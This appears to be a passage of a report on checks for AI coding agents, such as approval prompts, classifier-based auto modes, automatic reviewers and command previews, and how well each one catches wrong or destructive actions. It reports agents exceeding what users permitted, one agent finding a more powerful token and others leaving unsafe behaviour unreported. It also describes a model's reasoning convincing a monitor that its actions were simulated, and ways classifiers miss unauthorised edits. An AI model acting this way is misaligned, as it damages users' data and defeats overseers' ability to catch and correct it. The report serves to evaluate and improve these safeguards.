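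Another monitor reads records after a run and looks for sabotage and extreme recklessness. It flagged about half of Opus 4.7's actions during the attack, but only about 1% of Mythos 5's. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that everything was simulated, and the monitor, itself a language model, accepted this. When the researchers removed the reasoning and left only the messages, actions and results, the monitor flagged about 50% of Mythos 5's actions.

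OpenAI had found that monitors generally detect more misbehaviour when they can read an agent's reasoning. The internal research model's run supports this, since the monitor caught that incident only because the agent had noticed the harm and described it in its reasoning. A monitor could first judge the actions without seeing the reasoning, then read the reasoning for admissions of harm. An agent's claim that its victims are imaginary should not be enough to cancel a warning based on its actions.

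## Checks built into AI agents and how well they work

Anthropic tested its monitors on records of past attacks, but a check can prevent a mistake only if it acts before the command runs. In coding agents, the user can now approve each command first, a second AI model can review it, or the agent can ask a question before proceeding. All three checks depend on a person or a model recognising that something may be wrong. Other protections, such as a token that is valid only in a test environment, work even if nobody suspects anything.

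### Approval prompts

An approval prompt shows the user a command and waits for a yes or no. Claude Code worked this way by default until August 2026. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approved 93% of prompts, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a later rate of 97%.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, because a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of commands if 97% were harmless. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers working on code in a test environment. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

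The testers may have been less careful because their own data was not at risk, although they knew they were being evaluated. The commands were also visibly dangerous. A command with a wrong target often looks ordinary, so people may catch even fewer of those.

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to remove old build files and recompile a program. The agent proposes `make clean && make`, where `clean` refers to instructions in a file called the Makefile. Those instructions delete only the `build` folder in one project, but delete the source code and the project's history in another. The approval prompt is identical in both cases, so the user would have to open the Makefile to tell the difference. Prompts that show a volume identifier have the same problem.

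People look more closely at some requests than others. According to Anthropic, users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code submits for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Part of the difference must be taste, since a user can dislike a safe plan. But a plan also explains what the agent intends to do, which a bare command often doesn't, so the user can compare it with what they wanted.

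*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends testing reviewers much as Anthropic did, by planting wrong but harmless proposals and blocking them before they take effect. It also recommends checking whether the approval prompt shows the affected resource and the consequence. If approval has become a formality, the agent is more autonomous in practice than its settings suggest.

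Many users avoid the prompts. In Anthropic's August figures, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skips them. Almost half of active command-line users had written a rule that let certain shell commands run without approval. Many of those rules covered all Python programs, which can delete anything the user can.

### How experienced users supervise

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes how users' supervision of Claude Code changed with experience while manual approval was still the default. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions this had risen to more than 40%. Newer users interrupted it in 5% of turns and experienced users in around 9%, where a turn is the work between a user's message and the agent's next stop.

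Anthropic infers that experienced users stop approving every step and instead watch for trouble. The rise in interruptions supports this, but is weak evidence that users would stop a bad deletion. Users interrupted most often to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Those problems develop over minutes, whereas the deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds.

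Users often correct an agent after it has acted. In *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real coding sessions, people interrupted Claude Code in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns but pushed back after roughly 46% of prompts. Objecting afterwards is enough when the agent has written a bad function, which it can rewrite, but too late when it has deleted a database.

### Auto mode, a classifier in place of the user

In Claude Code's auto mode, another AI model decides whether a command may run. Anthropic made this the default for most individual and team subscribers in August, and *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists it as the built-in starting mode on every plan from version 2.1.283. Each action takes one of three routes:

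1. Reading and searching go ahead without review.
2. So do edits to files inside the project folder, because the user can normally undo them with version control, which stores earlier versions of the files.
3. Everything else, including shell commands, goes to the classifier. A quick first stage answers yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags the action, a second stage reasons about it at greater length.

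The classifier was designed to see the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its earlier commands. This keeps the agent from winning approval with its explanations, as Mythos 5 in effect did when a monitor accepted its claims about a simulation. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer alternative. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the decision goes to the user.

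Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 ordinary actions by its own employees and on 52 real "overeager" actions, in which Claude tried something dangerous that went beyond its instructions.

| | Ordinary actions blocked | Overeager actions missed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage removes most of the false alarms but lets through more of the dangerous actions. The 17% miss rate is based on nine misses in only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The cases came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it later, so they exclude errors that nobody noticed. A false alarm does little harm here because the agent usually just tries another way, whereas in radiotherapy it would delay a patient already on the table. Anthropic could therefore accept more false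 alarms to get fewer misses, at least for deletions.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user might ask an agent to "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed set of code changes, and the agent might overwrite the shared history of the code. The classifier detects something that resembles permission but does not check whether it covers the action.

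### What the classifier can know about a target

Anthropic's internal log includes an example very similar to the case of the three virtual machines. A user said "cancel my job", and the agent searched the cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. Auto mode should block this because the user never named that job, which might belong to somebody else.

But if the user never named "job abc123", the classifier as first designed could not tell whether the agent had looked up the identifier or made it up, because it did not see the search results. Anthropic accepted this weakness to protect the classifier from hostile text in those results. The classifier could object that the user had not specified the target, but it could not tell whether the target was correct.

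Anthropic has since begun giving the classifier the repository's current status before a Git command that could discard uncommitted work. The status shows what the command would affect. This would help someone like the user whose uncommitted work was on machine 6, but it does not protect a volume hosted by a cloud company.

### Auto mode in tests

In Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, far more than the testers did. The testers had stopped only six of the 116 commands it missed, so requiring their approval as well as the classifier's would have raised the number caught from 937 to 943 out of 1,053. A reviewer who clicks through prompts therefore adds little protection beyond the classifier.

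Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. The agent took a harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, as serious as deleting rows from a production database, in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. This comparison is less convincing than the experiment because users chose their own modes, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and because the sample included only flagged sessions.

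An independent test of auto mode found much worse results. For *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 requests in which the user's general intention was clear but the exact target, scope or risk often was not. One request was to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" in a system that also held similar jobs for other tickets and other people. The agents, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, took 253 actions that changed something, and 142 of these went beyond what the user had permitted. Auto mode allowed 115 of the 142, or 81%.

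Two weaknesses produced that figure. In 51 cases, the agent edited a file inside the project, and the classifier never reviews such edits. For instance, if the command for deleting a stored object was missing, the agent might remove the object's entry from a file that listed the system's contents. The classifier reviewed the other 91 unauthorised actions and allowed 64 of them (70.3%). It also blocked 31.9% of the legitimate actions it reviewed.

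When the request named a single target, 94.4% of the unauthorised actions got through, compared with 77.6% for the broadest requests. Ji and colleagues suggest that cancelling one job looks more routine than cancelling four, although differences in the kinds of task also contributed to the gap. If they are right, the classifier detects large deletions better than misdirected ones.

The 81% does not contradict Anthropic's 17%, because Anthropic used accidents from ordinary work, while Ji and colleagues deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side. They ran the test in spring 2026, and Anthropic has changed the classifier since. The test does show that the classifier finds ambiguous targets much harder than the 17% suggests. Anthropic warns of the same weakness in *Auto mode for Claude Code*, saying that risky actions may pass "if user intent is ambiguous" or if Claude lacks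 context about the user's environment.

### Codex's automatic reviewer

OpenAI's Codex runs in a sandbox, a restricted area in which the agent can read files, edit a chosen folder and run local commands. If the agent needs to do something outside the sandbox, a separate reviewer agent considers the request, the user's intent and the likely effect. OpenAI's *Auto-review* stresses that switching on this reviewer does not enlarge the sandbox and only changes who answers the agent's requests to act outside it.

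*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with 10,000 actions from internal use at OpenAI. The agent carried out 9,280 of them inside the sandbox and asked permission to leave it for the other 720. The reviewer approved 713 of these requests and refused seven. In four of the refused cases the agent found a safer way to proceed, and in three it stopped to ask the user. With manual approval, the user would have had to answer all 720 requests.

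The reviewer refused 90.3% of a set of synthetic overeager actions and missed 9.7%. This miss rate is not comparable to auto mode's 17%, because OpenAI's cases were artificial and Anthropic's had happened in real work. Trębacz and colleagues say that the reviewer does not guarantee security and that testers misled it into approving commands.

The more important limitation for wrong targets is that the reviewer never checks actions inside the sandbox. If an agent is allowed to write to a project folder and deletes the wrong files there, no request reaches the reviewer. The sandbox does limit the damage. A writable area that covered only the project would have protected the home folders that Codex users lost in July.

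### When agents ask

A question from the agent can be the cheapest check of all. Suppose a question costs the user one minute, and the answer would prevent the mistake. Asking is worthwhile if

P(wrong target) × cost of the mistake > cost of asking

If there is a 10% chance that an agent has the wrong target, it should ask whenever the mistake would waste more than ten minutes. By this rule, an agent should ask more often when it is less sure of the target or when more is at stake.

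Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Coding Agents Are Guessing* that agents do the first and mostly neglect the second. They built 69 tasks, such as deleting an old branch of code or restarting a service, and wrote 32 versions of the request for each. The versions varied in how clearly they stated the action, how precisely they identified the target, and whether a mistake would affect a contained system or a shared one. The correct action was the same in every version of a task. Five combinations of model and agent software attempted all 2,208 requests, with approval prompts switched off.

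When the request identified the target exactly, agents that acted touched something they should not have in 9.6% of runs. This rose to 75.1% when the request used a phrase that fitted several things, such as "the old one". The agents asked more often as the target became vaguer, but not nearly often enough. With the vaguest targets, the most cautious combination still went ahead in 36.4% of runs, and the least cautious in 81.3%.

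Agents acted about as often when a mistake would reach a shared or production system (64.0% of runs) as when it would be contained (65.5%). Ji and colleagues suggest that an agent with several possible targets has an obvious question to ask, namely which one the user means, whereas a more dangerous setting leaves nothing unspecified to ask about.

The software around the model also matters. The same small OpenAI model asked a question in 31.8% of runs in Codex but in only 10.5% in another program, OpenCode, where it more often stopped without asking. The researchers suspect that Codex makes asking easier by giving the model a specific tool for it. DeepSeek-v4 asked in 1.7% of runs and Claude Haiku 4.5 in about 40%. Most of these models are small, and all are older than the best current ones, so the percentages may not hold for current agents. The difference between the two programs is more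 likely to last, because it does not depend on how capable the model is.

Evidence from real use is mixed. In Anthropic's February data, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. In *SWE-chat*, it asked in only 3.0% to 3.2% of turns, less often than users interrupted. Neither rate measures whether the agent asked at the right moments, which Anthropic acknowledges about its own figures. Claude Code most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops). It also stopped to clarify vague requests (13%) and to get approval for an action (11%).

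An agent that follows the rule above needs a good estimate of its chance of being wrong, but the agents that Kaddour and colleagues tested were overconfident about their success at a whole task. An overconfident agent would skip many questions worth asking. Ji and colleagues recorded whether agents asked questions but did not measure their confidence, so neither study shows whether an agent's stated confidence predicts a wrong target.

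Even a well-calibrated agent asks questions only when it notices a possible problem, and it sees no sign of one when a wrong identifier works, as happened at PocketOS.

Agents also can't be relied on to report overstepping. In *Agent Meltdowns*, Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026) gave agents ordinary tasks and simulated everyday errors, such as missing files and unavailable web pages. The agents behaved unsafely in 1,244 of 1,920 runs (64.8%) and didn't tell the user about roughly half of the unsafe behaviours.

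### Previews of what a command will do

A preview replaces a guess about a command with a record of its effects. Wu and colleagues built a system called Caper that produces one automatically:

1. It saves a copy of the isolated environment in which the agent works.
2. It runs the proposed command there with the network switched off, and records which files change, which sensitive files the command reads and which connections it attempts.
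3. It sends a short report to a second AI model, which compares the effects with the user's request.
4. If the model approves, the changes stay. If not, Caper restores the saved copy and tells the agent why.

The researchers tested this on 102 tasks in which an innocent-looking tool destroyed a file it should have left alone. Each task had a harmless version with the same request and the same command. In Claude Code, 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm with auto mode's own classifier, compared with 6.9% when Caper replaced it. Both the agent and the reviewer ran on models from other companies, so the 62.7% does not measure auto mode as Anthropic sells it. The comparison is still fair because both checks used the same models.

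The preview worked because its report of observed effects gave the reviewer an independent check. A reviewer that read the whole conversation but saw no effects could not tell the dangerous tasks from their harmless twins, and it blocked 61.8% of the twins. With the report, the same reviewer blocked 1.0% of them. Asking the model to predict the effects also reduced harm, but it still blocked 61.8% of the twins.

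Running the command this way added only about half a second when the reviewer approved the command and 1.5 seconds when it did not. The review itself took about three seconds, with or without the report.

The timing of the preview also matters. YoloFS, another system in the comparison, showed the agent a summary of its changes after each command and left the agent to undo any damage. With YoloFS, 35.3% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. Being able to undo an action helps only if someone realises it needs undoing, and in 36 runs the agent undid nothing. Of those runs, 33 ended badly.

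Caper can restore files in its own environment, but it cannot take back a request that has reached another company's computers, so it switches the network off. For a deletion like the one at PocketOS, its report would show an attempted connection to the hosting company but not which database the request would destroy. The hosting company would have to supply that part of the preview.

### One deletion request, check by check

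Suppose a developer asks an agent to delete an old test volume. The right one is `vol-41c7`, but the agent sends the hosting company a request to delete `vol-47c1`. In one version of this example, `vol-47c1` holds the production database. In the other, it holds a colleague's data in the same staging environment as the test volume. The company takes deleted volumes offline at once but keeps their data for 48 hours.

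| Check | Production database | Colleague's data in staging |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approval prompt showing only the identifier | Probably passes | Probably passes |
| Classifier that sees only messages and commands | May block, without knowing which volume it is | May block, without knowing which volume it is |
| Question from the agent | None, if the agent sees no ambiguity | None, if the agent sees no ambiguity |
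| Token limited to staging | Blocks | Passes |
| Preview with name, environment and owner | Exposes the error | Exposes the error, but only through the name and owner |
| 48-hour delay | Passes, but the data is recoverable | Passes, but the data is recoverable |
| Separate backup | Passes, but most data is recoverable | Passes, and helps only if the backup covers staging |

The classifier could reasonably block both requests, because the developer never named `vol-47c1` and deletion is hard to undo. But the same reasons would apply to the correct request for `vol-41c7`. If the developer then confirms that the agent should delete "the old test volume", the classifier may treat this as permission to delete the wrong volume.

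The staging token is the only check in the table that reliably stops the production deletion even if no person or system recognizes the mistake. It fails if the agent finds a more powerful token, as the agent at PocketOS did. It also takes effort to set up. Anthropic describes sandboxing, which has a similar purpose, as safe but "high-maintenance", because each new ability needs its own configuration. A token that covers all of staging also doesn't protect the colleague, because it gives the agent access to both volumes.

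A preview helps in both versions, provided that somebody compares it with the request. A developer learns almost nothing from "Delete `vol-47c1`" but would find it hard to approve "delete the volume *customer-bookings* in production, last changed eight seconds ago" by accident. Such previews could be limited to irreversible actions, which Anthropic estimates make up 0.8% of the actions agents take through its public programming interface. At that rate, 1,000 actions would produce eight prompts, few enough that the user might read them. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, and its experiment suggests that reviewers need to see more than the bare command.

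The delay and the backup limit the loss from the wrong request but don't block it. In the first version, customers would complain within minutes that the service was down, and the developer could cancel the deletion. Without the delay, the company could restore a nightly backup and lose at most a day of bookings, provided that it stored the backup somewhere the agent's token could not reach. In the second version, everything customers use would still work, so if the colleague were on holiday, the 48 hours could run out before anyone looked for the data.
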